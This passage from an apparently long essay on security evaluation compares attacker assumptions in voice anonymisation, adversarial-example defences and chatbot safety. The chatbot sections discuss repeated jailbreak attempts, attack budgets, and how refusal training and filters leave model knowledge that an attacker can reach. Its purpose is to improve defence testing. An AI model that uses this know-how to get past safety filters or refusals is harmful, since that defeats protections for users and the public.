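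The organisers built the 2026 attacker on this work. They supply a recogniser pretrained on the same roughly 9,000 hours of converted speech, and each team fine-tunes it on its own anonymised speech (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*). Against this attacker, B5 has an EER of 21.28%. B2, a signal-processing baseline, has 4.71%, barely above the 3.91% for unprotected recordings. These figures are not strictly comparable with those from 2024, because the organisers have added pairs of a man and a woman to the test. An attacker doesn't know whether the anonymiser has changed the apparent sex of a voice, but where it hasn't, the two voices are easy to tell apart, which may by itself lower the EER.

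The 2026 challenge also has a multilingual track. One baseline, BM3, resynthesises speech from a transcript without copying the original intonation. Its EER is 22.69% in English but between 45% and 48% in French, Spanish and German. The anonymiser may protect speakers of those languages better, possibly because it gets more of their words wrong. Or the attacker may be worse at those languages, since the converted speech used to pretrain it came from English readers.

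### Rhythm, accent and choice of words

Anonymisers mainly change timbre, the quality that makes two people sound different when they sing the same note. In *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues investigated how well an attacker could identify speakers from the remaining cues, such as intonation, rhythm, accent and speaking style.

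Bakari and colleagues converted more than a million utterances to voices picked at random from a set of 99, then trained a recogniser to identify the original speakers. The conversion preserved the timing of the speech but gave it a timbre unrelated to the original speaker. They also trained a version of the recogniser on converted LibriSpeech recordings to match the test speech more closely. This version had an equal error rate of 6.8% on unprotected speech, which suggests that much of a speaker's identity lies outside timbre. The researchers caution that some of the original timbre may have survived the conversion.

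A lazy-informed attacker with the official recogniser had an EER of 49.5% against B4, which is no better than guessing. The EER fell to 30.7% when the attacker instead used the recogniser trained on converted LibriSpeech. An attacker who used this second recogniser to compare altered speech with original recordings did slightly better, at 28.1%. Bakari and colleagues class this attacker as ignorant, although someone who doesn't know the speech was altered would have little reason to train on converted voices.

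The special training gave a semi-informed attacker little benefit. After retraining on B4's output, the specially trained recogniser had an EER of 14.8%, compared with 14.5% for a similar recogniser that had started from ordinary speech. Retraining on anonymised speech apparently teaches a recogniser to use these clues anyway. The larger improvement came from using a recogniser based on WavLM, a big pretrained speech model. The official 2024 recogniser was smaller, and Bakari and colleagues found that its training did not converge properly with the organisers' settings.

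Their WavLM attacker also reduced the EER of T8-5, the best protected system in Arefeen and colleagues' tests, to 22.8%. None of the seven anonymisers has an EER above 23% against the strongest of these attacks on it, so the organisers' figure of more than 25% for the best systems is out of date.

Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues later looked at accent alone in *Identity Leakage Through Accent Cues in Voice Anonymisation* (2026). They gave a classifier 1,300 recordings in 13 English accents. It identified the accent correctly in 57% of recordings before anonymisation, 28% after B4 and 8% after B5, the rate expected from guessing. B4 protected speakers unevenly. The classifier still recognised 62% of the recordings with an accent from England, but only 2% of those with a Malaysian accent.

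The classifier also recognised 56% of Canadian recordings after B5, which Bakari and colleagues take as a sign of unequal protection. But they also suggest that some systems push all speakers towards North American accents. A classifier that labels most voices Canadian will label most Canadian recordings correctly, even if it can't detect the speakers' original accents.

Accent by itself is a weak clue to identity. When the researchers tried to recognise LibriSpeech speakers with an accent model, the EER stayed above 44% for six of the seven original targets. Accent would be far more useful in a small group, where a speaker might be the only Scot.

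People's words can also identify them. Aloradi, Gaznepoglu and colleagues (2025) built an attacker that uses the text of each recording as well as its sound, and found that the text improved re-identification. It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary speech, because LibriSpeech speakers read aloud from books, and shared vocabulary may indicate the same book rather than the same person.

### What the weaker attackers still reveal

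Bakari and colleagues tested ignorant and lazy-informed attackers in their first paper as well as semi-informed ones. Their EERs for T10-2 reveal a problem that a semi-informed score alone would hide:

| Recogniser's initial training | Ignorant | Lazy-informed | Semi-informed (after retraining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 2024 recogniser | 36.2% | 35.9% | 40.8% |
| WavLM, ordinary speech | 32.8% | 34.7% | 32.2% |
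| WavLM, converted speech | 23.6% | 22.1% | 29.2% |
| WavLM, converted LibriSpeech | 14.5% | 14.4% | Not reported |

A semi-informed attacker can do anything that a lazy-informed attacker can, simply by not retraining. Similarly, a lazy-informed attacker can leave the reference recordings as they are. If P stands for true protection, then:

$$P_{\text{semi-informed}} \le P_{\text{lazy-informed}} \le P_{\text{ignorant}}$$

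Scores that clearly break this order suggest that the better-informed attacker was badly built. In the first and third rows of the table, retraining on T10-2's speech made the attack worse. In the 2019 experiment, the semi-informed attacker also did worse than the ignorant one against per-speaker targets.

The irregular training speech is a better explanation than the one Bakari and colleagues suggest, which is that T10-2 may be unusually good at hiding rhythm and style. In their own results, T10-2 was the easiest of the seven anonymisers to attack with a recogniser designed to use those clues. The team that won against T8-5 could not apply its method to T10-2 because the pairs of anonymised recordings did not match. Arefeen and colleagues' results also support this explanation. Their recogniser had an EER of 24.7% when they trained it only on T10-2's speech, and 8.5% when they trained it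 only on speech from other voice converters. They think that some of those converters resemble T10-2, which may account for part of the difference.

A lazy-informed score would have revealed the problem in 2024 without any new attack. The official recogniser had an EER of 35.9% before retraining, so T10-2 did not belong in the 40% category. This check was the main loss when the organisers stopped reporting the weaker attackers.

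Comparing attacker tiers can also help locate a leak. In the accent study, when B4 had altered only one of two recordings, the ignorant attacker could hardly tell whether the speakers had the same accent (EER 48.5%). When B4 had altered both, the EER fell to 38.8%. Bakari and colleagues infer that B4 gives people with similar accents similar new voices, a flaw that a designer could try to fix.

Organisers still have a strong case for ranking entries by the semi-informed attacker, since K2 would do well under a more lenient rule, but they can rank by one attacker and publish the scores for all. In 2026 they are collecting lazy-informed scores again, though only for later analysis. If an entry has a lower EER against the lazy-informed attacker than against the semi-informed one, its official rank will still be based on the higher figure.

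## Knowledge, skill, access and budget as separate assumptions

Only two of the three steps between the standard attackers add knowledge, although the attackers appear to form a single scale of knowledge. The step from lazy-informed to semi-informed adds only retraining, as Tomashenko and colleagues also point out. Retraining requires labelled speech, computing time and enough skill to train a recogniser properly.

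The 2020 organisers also list what defines a privacy scenario: the kind of data, the information that counts as personal, what the data are for, which data the attackers can get and what they already know. The list leaves out skill and computing time, which are part of the attacker's resources. It helps to separate skill, which is how good an attack someone can build, from budget, which is the time, money and number of attempts they can spend on it.

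### Why more knowledge cannot weaken the best attack

Let k stand for what an attacker knows, and hold their access, skill and budget fixed. A(k) is the set of attacks they could carry out, and E(D, a) is the error rate that attack a leaves them with against defence D. True protection is the lowest of these error rates:

$$P(D,k)=\min_{a\in A(k)}E(D,a)$$

Now suppose the attacker learns more, so that k′ includes everything in k. They can still run every attack in A(k) by ignoring what they have learned. The larger set contains the smaller one, so its minimum cannot be higher:

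$$k\subseteq k'\;\Rightarrow\;A(k)\subseteq A(k')\;\Rightarrow\;P(D,k')\le P(D,k)$$

The definition of A(k) must exclude lucky guesses. A semi-informed attacker who happened to pick the target voice that the anonymiser gave Anna would be running the informed attacker's attack. If that counted, both attackers would have the same A(k) and knowledge would make no difference. A(k) should therefore contain only procedures that someone could write down without the missing information. "Pick one of the 100 targets at random" is such a procedure, and its error rate is an average over all the picks.

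Measured protection, M(D,k), covers only the attacks in A(k) that testers have tried, so it is an upper bound on P(D,k). Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, drew the same distinction for image classifiers. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the loss under the worst permitted alteration of an image and the loss that the attack achieves. One defence, which cleans up images before classifying them, had 75% accuracy under its original evaluation and 0% under their stronger attack.

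A weak attack always makes a defence look better than it is, and testing on more images or speakers does not correct the error. By contrast, ordinary measurement error in a classifier's average loss on fresh images can go in either direction and shrinks as the sample grows.

### Giving each tier the best result found

Measured protection can rise with the attacker's knowledge if testers use a worse attack for the more knowledgeable attacker. In the 2019 experiment with one target voice per speaker, it rose from 32.20% against the ignorant attacker to 43.03% against the semi-informed one. The semi-informed attacker could have used the ignorant attacker's method, so true protection against the semi-informed attacker was at most 32.20%, sampling error aside. The additional measured protection of about 11 points reflects a poor attack. Srivastava and colleagues warned that finding the best attacker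 of a given type "is a hard problem".

The remedy is to give each tier the lowest error rate found at that tier or any tier below it:

$$M^*(D,k)=\min_{j\,:\,k_j\subseteq k}M(D,k_j)$$

The result is still an upper bound, but often a tighter one. In the 2019 experiment, the semi-informed figure for per-speaker targets drops to 32.20%. These targets still protect against this attacker better than the other two options do, but by a smaller margin.

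Picking the lowest of many noisy results can make a defence look slightly worse than it is. Testers can avoid this by using one group of speakers to choose the attack and another to measure its error rate. They also have to check that the upper tier includes the lower one, because an attacker who knows more but has fewer recordings may be unable to run the lower tier's attack.

A real attacker may not know which attack is best. Someone who has the anonymiser may assume that retraining always helps, do it badly and end up with an error rate of 43%. If the aim is to predict how often typical attackers succeed, the average error rate over the attacks people choose would be more useful than the minimum.

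But a semi-informed attacker can test both attacks in advance on anonymised recordings of people whose identities they know, and keep the better one. The 2019 attackers had 460 hours of labelled speech for this. The objection is stronger when the anonymiser runs only on a company's servers, so that attackers cannot practise on it. In that case the tester is making an assumption about access and should state it. Even then, the protection may not last, because anyone can publish a method that works.

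### How much skill matters within a tier

*The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) calls the semi-informed attack model the most reliable test of privacy. Six months later, *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* acknowledged that the attacker supplied to the teams was not the strongest implementation of that model. For example, the attacker did not use similarities in what people say or the way a particular anonymiser picks its target voices. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the attack model and the second is about one implementation of it. Entrants to the Attacker Challenge then cut the equal error rate (EER) by up to 44% while keeping to the semi-informed model.

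Bauer, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization*, exploited the way B1 picks the 100 voices it averages. In the version they attacked, B1 draws them at random from the 200 voices in a public collection that least resemble Anna's, so her new voice still depends on her old one. The attack requires no training. The attacker runs recordings of 29 suspects through B1 and picks the suspect whose anonymised embedding lies closest to that of the published speech.

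The researchers compared this attack with a neural network they trained to identify the speaker. They also varied whether the attacker had the original versions of the anonymised recordings or other recordings of the user. The table gives the share of correct identifications, which would be about 3% by guessing.

| Attack | Other recordings of the user | The same recordings, before anonymisation |
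|---|---|---|
| Comparing embeddings | 76.3% | 100% |
| Trained neural network | 19.6% | 34.5% |

Here the method mattered more than the recordings. An attacker with the better method and different recordings did far better than one with the worse method and the original recordings. The better attack was also faster, taking 2 minutes compared with 12 for training the network, after the roughly 21 minutes of anonymising speech that both attacks require. The recogniser in the VoicePrivacy evaluation can take up to 10 hours to train.

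The network was a weak attack, however, as it had little speech to learn from and recognised only 70.1% of speakers even without anonymisation. The ranking of the two attacks also reversed when B1 replaced each voice with a single one drawn at random. With other recordings of the user, the network identified 14.6% of speakers in that case and the embedding comparison 11.2%. A tester who ran only one of the two attacks would have overestimated at least one version of the defence.

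### Detecting a badly trained attacker

In *The Risks and Detection of Overestimated Privacy Protection in Voice Anonymisation*, Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025) lowered a published anonymiser's EER from 40.80% to 10.38% by training the attacker differently. The anonymiser computes each new voice from the original by a fixed rule, so two similar-sounding recordings of Anna get similar new voices, much as if she had a single target voice. A recogniser trained on such speech learns to tell the target voices apart, as probably happened in the 2019 experiment. Panariello and colleagues removed this clue by choosing the target voices in the training speech at random.

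They repeated the test with B3, modified to give each speaker one target. The EER was 44.78% when the attacker's training speech also had one target per speaker, and 27.31% when it had a new target for each utterance. This supports the same explanation for the 2019 result.

The original evaluation of the first anonymiser also assumed that the attacker knew the design but lacked the defender's trained copy of the part that computes the new voices, and so had to retrain it. The label "semi-informed" does not indicate this limit on access. Such limits can weaken an attack considerably. When Panariello and colleagues trained an attacker on a version of B5 with one component replaced, its EER against the real B5 rose from 34.34% to 43.71%.

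One proposed check can flag a poor attack before anyone has found a better one. The tester holds out a tenth of the attacker's training speech and measures the EER on both that and the test speech. The EER is always lower on the held-out speech, because the recogniser was trained on other speech from the same speakers, but an unusually large gap suggests that it has learned the wrong cues. For a recogniser trained and tested on B3, the EER was 11% on the held-out speech and 27% on the test speech. For one trained on B3 and tested on B4, it was 10% and 44%.

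The researchers judged "unusually large" against a few reference cases, including B3, B4 and B5, that they assumed to be well tested. Later attacks lowered the EERs of all three by more than 11 points. The check can therefore detect a recogniser that has learned the wrong thing, but it may well pass an attack that is merely weaker than the best available.

### Repeated attempts

Someone attacking a chatbot can try more than once. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A success rate of 1% therefore gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. A defence that cuts the success rate to 0.1% reduces this to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance, because for small probabilities the result depends almost entirely on the success rate multiplied by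 the number of attempts. Readers can therefore learn little about risk from a success rate per attempt unless the tester also states how many attempts the attacker can make.

Repeated attempts may not be independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Someone with 100 keys, one of which fits, will open the door within 100 tries if they set aside each key that fails, but has only a 63% chance if they pick a key at random every time. The defender benefits when a model always gives the same answer to the same request, because a hundred identical requests then amount to one try. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this fault in their own tests of repeated jailbreak attempts and had to rerun them. They recommend counting the distinct responses.

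Even when the tries are independent, the formula can mislead if a tester applies it to an average over many tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 harmful requests, and an attack works half the time on two of them and never on the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 tries the attacker has succeeded on 2% of the requests, not 63%. With n tries and a success rate pᵢ on task i, the average over N tasks satisfies

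$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

where p̄ is the average success rate. The two sides are equal for n > 1 only if every task is equally hard.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, observed this effect in data on repeated jailbreak attempts. On each harmful request, the chance that every try fails shrank exponentially, as the formula implies. The average of this chance over all requests fell much more slowly for most models, because a few requests had very low success rates. A short test can easily miss such requests. If an attack works once in 1,000 tries, a tester who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no success. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore estimate how success rates are distributed across requests and use this to forecast how often attackers with a larger budget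 would succeed.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how far a rate per attempt can mislead. They made 100 tries at each of 100 harmful tasks against two defences on the same model. The first defence, which asks the model to judge each request before answering, stopped 99.8% of tries. The second, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. The first let through about one-twentieth as many tries as the second, yet it failed at least once on 12 tasks, compared with 10 for the second. The formula would have given about 18 and 99 tasks if every try that got through had been a success and all tasks had been equally hard. The classifier presumably failed repeatedly on the same few tasks.

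An attacker also has to recognise a success. Someone who asks for malware but can't program may not know which of 100 answers works. The defender can also limit the attacker's budget. If a provider suspends an account after ten tries, and each try has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has just under a 10% chance of succeeding at least once with that account, but may be able to open another.

### Knowing something about the speaker

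The standard voice tiers cover only what the attacker knows about the anonymiser. An attacker may also know something about the person, such as where they live. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* tests how much this helps, using a measure from Vauquier and colleagues called singling out. The attacker compares one person's anonymised reference speech with one anonymised recording from each person in the dataset, and sets the match threshold so that one person should match on average. The attack succeeds if exactly one person matches, even if it is the wrong person, so a success rate of 72% does not mean that the attacker identifies 72% of speakers.

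Few public datasets pair voices with detailed personal information, and collecting such data would endanger the speakers' privacy. The researchers therefore took real recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, and assigned the speakers fictional addresses based on the population statistics of Rutland, a small English county. The attacker might know someone's census area and household size, and could then rule out everyone whose details did not match.

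A smaller pool of candidates can make someone easier to single out even if the voice reveals nothing. In the extreme case, only one person fits the address. To separate this effect from the voice's contribution, the researchers calculated how often a random rule would succeed in a pool of n people. If each person matches independently with probability 1/n, the chance of exactly one match is

$$P_{\text{ref}}(n)=n\cdot\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}$$

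This is 100% for one person, 50% for two and about 37% for a large pool. Any success above this rate is evidence that the voice helped. The table gives results for a dataset of 12,800 people with one test recording each.

| Attacker | Side information | Average pool | Success rate | Expected by chance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informed | None | 12,800 | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.012 |
| Semi-informed | Census area | 123 | 0.585 | 0.370 | 0.215 |
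| Semi-informed | Area, lives alone | 24 | 0.718 | 0.378 | 0.340 |
| Ignorant | None | 12,800 | 0.343 | 0.368 | −0.025 |
| Ignorant | Area, lives alone | 24 | 0.395 | 0.378 | 0.017 |

With the audio alone, the semi-informed attacker hardly beat chance. Knowing the census area and that the target lived alone raised the success rate from 0.380 to 0.718, while the rate expected by chance rose by only 0.010. Almost all of the increase therefore depended on the voice. But the voice was useful only because the attacker's knowledge had narrowed the pool from 12,800 people, many of whom sound enough like the target to confuse the recogniser, to 24, among whom there may be none. The excess of 0.340 over chance therefore required both the voice and the background knowledge.

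Knowing the addresses of only 10% of the speakers was enough to raise the attacker's overall success rate. Having more speech also helped. In a pool of 3,200 people, the success rate of a semi-informed attacker without side information rose from 0.42 with one recording per person to 0.95 with 30, so knowing addresses could add little.

The figures are limited evidence about real places because the addresses are fictional. The researchers assigned them without regard to how people sounded, so a local accent could not reveal where someone lived. With real addresses it might, if it survived anonymisation. An accent might also be less useful for telling people apart when everyone left in the pool shares it.

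The ignorant attacker who knew the address and household size also had a slightly higher success rate than the semi-informed attacker who knew neither (0.395 against 0.380). The ignorant attacker knows more about the person, while the semi-informed attacker knows more about the anonymiser, so neither can necessarily run the other's attack. The inequality for nested tiers therefore does not predict which should do better, and a tester concerned about both attackers has to test each one.

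## Should a test assume that the attacker knows the defence?

Before choosing an attack, testers have to decide how much the attacker knows about the defence. Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows everything except the key. Many security researchers want AI developers to assume the same. Others object that such attackers are rare, and that testing only against them is a poor measure of the danger a system faces.

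### Kerckhoffs's principle

The cryptographers' assumption goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), he listed six requirements for an army's cipher. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that no harm follows if the enemy obtains it. Another is that officers must be able to memorise the key and change it at will. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that security should depend only on the choice of key and designers should treat everything else as public. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system".

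Kerckhoffs objected to relying on the secrecy of tables, code books and machines. Even without treacherous clerks, he wrote, an army whose many officers carry the same code book risks losing it in every battle that one of them fights. If a book is lost, the army has to print and distribute a new one, whereas officers who lose a key only have to agree on another. He wanted a cipher that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

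Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought this excessive. They argued that most wartime orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that holds out that long is good enough, and that the army can always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages must stay secret for longer, such as a report from a besieged city to the army coming to relieve it. Once the enemy has worked out a key, they can read every later message that uses it. He considered changeable keys essential but warned against relying on an army to change them promptly during a long campaign.

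Kerckhoffs meant his requirements for systems that a whole army uses indefinitely. He accepted that many ingenious schemes were good enough for a brief exchange between a few people. He also required only that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, even if not mathematically. His principle therefore concerns what the attacker knows, and does not imply unlimited time or computing power.

Carlini and colleagues apply the same idea to machine learning. A defence may keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. New random numbers generated for each input usually qualify. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they received.

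In voice anonymisation, the semi-informed attacker is close to the enemy Kerckhoffs had in mind, because they have the anonymiser but don't know its random choices. The target voice works like a key, but an imperfect one, because a speaker who picks a new target for future recordings can't withdraw those already published.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Much of the evidence for strict testing in machine learning comes from three studies of image classifiers. They concern adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a model err.

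Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods of detecting adversarial images. They used three attackers. The zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the trained detector.

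One defence retrains the classifier with an extra category for adversarial images. In tests on handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the zero-knowledge attacker's images. The perfect-knowledge attacker ran the same attack directly on the retrained classifier and succeeded every time, with alterations only 10% larger than those needed against an unprotected classifier. The limited-knowledge attacker trained a copy on other data, attacked the copy and tried the resulting images on the real classifier. This worked 98% of the time, with alterations 4% larger than the same approach needed without the defence.

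The perfect-knowledge attacker evaded all ten detectors. Six also did much worse against the zero-knowledge attacker than their designers had believed, partly because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. They described only one detector as "not completely broken". That detector runs the classifier many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and checks whether the answers agree. On small colour photographs, attackers needed alterations about five times larger to get past it, though people still could not see them.

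Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven defences relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were as robust as claimed. Both used adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on altered images until it labels them correctly.

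One of the defeated defences resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the full range of random changes as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients over many random changes, which reduced the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%. The attack worked even though the defence chose a new random change for each image and the attackers did not know which one.

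By 2020 nearly all designers of new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen such defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and got past all of them, at least in part. They used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried. The designers' own tests were weak even though they knew their defences perfectly. Many had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

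Across the three studies, the attackers got past 30 of 32 defences at least partly. This is not a failure rate for defences in general, because Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with mathematical guarantees, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas. Tramèr and colleagues also stress that some of the underlying techniques may have merit. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale to large models. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly and gives little protection against kinds of attack left out of the training.

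### Testing the premises

The argument for assuming that the attacker knows the design has three premises: attackers can learn a design through leaks or probing, developers cannot easily replace a defence once it is in use, and testers cannot foresee who will attack. If all three are true, a developer who relies on a secret design may well face an attacker who knows it, and will have no quick remedy. A test should therefore hide from the attacker only what the designers meant to keep secret, such as a key.

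There is good evidence that designs leak. The Cedarville University textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as ways cipher systems fall into enemy hands. Kerckhoffs mentions a Spaniard who stole a French general's cipher during the Napoleonic Wars and used it to help recapture two towns. Software on users' own devices is exposed too, but a program on a company's server is harder to inspect. Some systems also give outsiders little to probe. For example, software that watches a network for intruders does not normally answer their queries.

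An attacker may not need every detail either. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker did almost as well with a copy it had trained itself as with the real classifier. But the attacker knew the type of defence and had training data similar in size and quality to the defender's. The experiment is good evidence that hiding a model's weights achieves little, but it did not test a defence whose whole design is secret.

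Some defences are much harder to replace than others. Nobody can take back published recordings or model weights, but a company that runs a filter on its own servers may be able to update it within days. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) why being able to update helps. If attackers have to choose their method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a new model to handle them. The defender has to notice the attack, though, and cannot undo the harm done before then.

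Testers can often foresee a good deal about who will attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognises the broadcast. A developer can study these people and test the software against their tricks. The developer will find it much harder to predict whether a more skilled attacker will join them, or what that attacker could do. The designers of the random-resizing defence were wrong even about which attacks were possible.

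All three premises are most plausible for a defence that many people hold and that is hard to change, which is the case Kerckhoffs had in mind. They are less plausible for a filter that one company keeps on its own servers and updates every week.

### The case for realistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on adversarial examples had mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. A typical test gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier but allowed only small changes to an image the attacker had not chosen. The boxing pirates may know nothing about the software, but they can change the picture as much as their viewers will tolerate. A classifier could withstand every small change and still fail to recognise a cropped picture. A test that gives the attacker full knowledge is therefore not a worst case if it restricts the attacker too tightly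 in other ways.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly questions how well the standard academic threat model applies to deployed systems, where attackers have methods besides adversarial examples.

Most attackers are not experts, either. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with people in industry, could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients to fool a model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that defending intrusion detectors against gradient attacks costs a lot and achieves little. Real intruders have no access to the detector's gradients, so their most practical option is to make simple changes blindly. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence, since a successful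 evasion may go unnoticed. But a developer with a limited budget who defends against an attack nobody uses has less money left to stop common ones.

Secrecy, account bans and fast patches can also deter people without making the underlying defence any stronger. If success is worth V to an attacker, an attack that works with probability p and costs C is worthwhile only if

$$pV > C$$

If a successful attack is worth $1,000 and one attempt in ten works, an attacker should spend less than $100 per attempt. A company that hides its design, bans suspicious accounts and patches every week might raise the cost to $150, and an attacker who cares only about money would give up. A test that gives the attacker the design, unlimited accounts and a target that never changes would not measure any of this protection.

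Worst-case tests can also hide important differences between defences. An expert might beat two filters every time, even though one stops 99% of novices and the other stops half. If a tester reports only the expert's results, both filters will look worthless, and a company might pick the worse one or use neither.

European privacy law also uses a realistic standard. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. Under recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, taking into account cost, time, available technology and technological developments. Data can therefore count as anonymous even if a far-fetched attack could identify someone. Whether data are anonymous matters for voice recordings because, as Champion notes, French and European regulators consider speech inherently biometric,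 and biometric data are subject to stricter rules than other personal data.

This standard probably rules out relying on tests against an ignorant attacker, because many anonymisers are public and retraining a recogniser on public speech takes hours. It would usually be too strong to assume that an outsider knows every random choice. However, the recital also covers any means that the data controller, the organisation responsible for the data, is reasonably likely to use. If that organisation keeps a record of everyone's target voice, its own staff could be informed attackers.

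### One expert can equip many novices

The case for realistic attackers is weakest where it assumes that each attacker needs their own expertise. One expert can publish an attack that thousands of others can run. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all their attacks, and Arefeen and colleagues released their pretrained model for attacking voice anonymisers. A novice with these tools may need little more than the ability to run a program.

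However, attack code published for one defence may be useless against another. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. Defenders can also read about an attack and respond, so publication does the most damage where they can't respond, as with recordings that are already public.

Attackers who don't compute gradients can search by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would follow much the same procedure as GCG, but try random changes and keep the best. This attacker would need some feedback from the target, and probably more attempts than one who uses gradients. Limits on queries and accounts would still help, but keeping the gradients secret would not be enough.

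Strict tests can also correct misleading comparisons from weak tests. Thermometer encoding, a defence that Athalye and colleagues examined, changes how pixel values are represented. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Against a stronger attack, the combination's accuracy was only 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The weaker test had made the worse defence look far better, much as weak attackers did in the VoicePrivacy rankings. A strict test can't distinguish between the two filters that an expert always beats, so a tester has to report the novices' results as well.

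Carlini and colleagues go further and see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, because they consider resisting such an attacker a bare minimum. Their position seems too strong if most attackers really are unaware of a system's defences. They do accept that a test's design depends on its purpose, so a spam filter needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system. For the car, a worst-case test can be useful even if nobody ever attacks it. If the system fails once in a billion cases, a deliberate search for failures is more likely to expose the fault than a million random trials, which have less than a 0.1% chance of doing so.

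Supporters of strict testing often also assume that attackers have ample computing power. Athalye and colleagues consider artificial limits on it meaningless, and Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs when they grant attackers of language models large resources. His principle concerns only knowledge of the system, so it does not support this assumption. A better reason for it is that a defence offers little security if anyone can overcome it with a day's use of rented computers. But a test can reasonably include limits that the defender enforces, such as a cap on queries, if the developer can show that they work.

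The best default seems to be an attacker who knows the design but faces whatever limits on access and budget the developer can demonstrate. A developer who wants credit for a secret design would have to explain why it will stay secret, or how quickly they could replace it.

### Choosing between two defences

Suppose a company has to choose between two filters. Filter A lets through 2% of novices' attempts and 60% of experts' attempts. Filter B lets through 10% and 20%. If a share q of all attempts comes from experts, A lets through fewer attempts when

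$$2(1-q)+60q<10(1-q)+20q$$

A lets through fewer attempts than B when q, the share of attempts that come from experts, is less than one in six. If q is 1%, A lets through about 2.6% of all attempts and B about 10.1%, so A looks clearly better.

But experts may do more damage when they succeed. If each of their successes causes ten times as much harm as a novice's, A is better only when experts make fewer than about 2% of the attempts.

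Now suppose that every attacker is a novice, but an expert may publish a method that makes novices as successful as experts. After publication, A lets through 60% of attempts and B lets through 20%. If the company uses the filter for a year and attempts arrive at a steady rate, A is better only if the method stays unpublished for at least ten months. But if the company can reliably patch A within a week, it should probably choose A. Otherwise, it should probably choose B.

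Using both filters might be better still, but the company would have to test the combination. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone.

The 2019 voice experiment by Srivastava and colleagues contains a real pair of this kind. The table gives the equal error rates. The rate for unaltered speech was 4.31%.

| Attacker | Disentanglement, new target per utterance | Vocal tract length normalisation, one target for everyone |
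|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 30.59% | 24.27% |
| Semi-informed | 5.42% | 12.84% |
| Informed | 5.52% | 4.71% |

Disentanglement protects speakers better against the ignorant attacker, and vocal tract length normalisation protects them better against the semi-informed one. The second method seems safer for published recordings, which nobody can patch, but only while the attacker doesn't know the target voice that every user shares. Anyone who finds that target in the software becomes an informed attacker, and the error rate falls to 4.71%. Kerckhoffs told the army not to rely on this kind of secret. Neither method is suitable for publishing recordings that must stay anonymous for years.

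## Refusal training and safety filters

A company that runs a chatbot can train the model to refuse harmful requests, put separate filters around it, or do both. Neither measure removes the model's knowledge, so an attacker only needs to find a request that gets past them. How hard this is depends on what the attacker can see, how often they can try, and whether they have a copy of the model.

### What the two measures leave in place

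Refusal training relies on examples, and an unusual request may resemble none of them. The model may then answer from knowledge it never lost.

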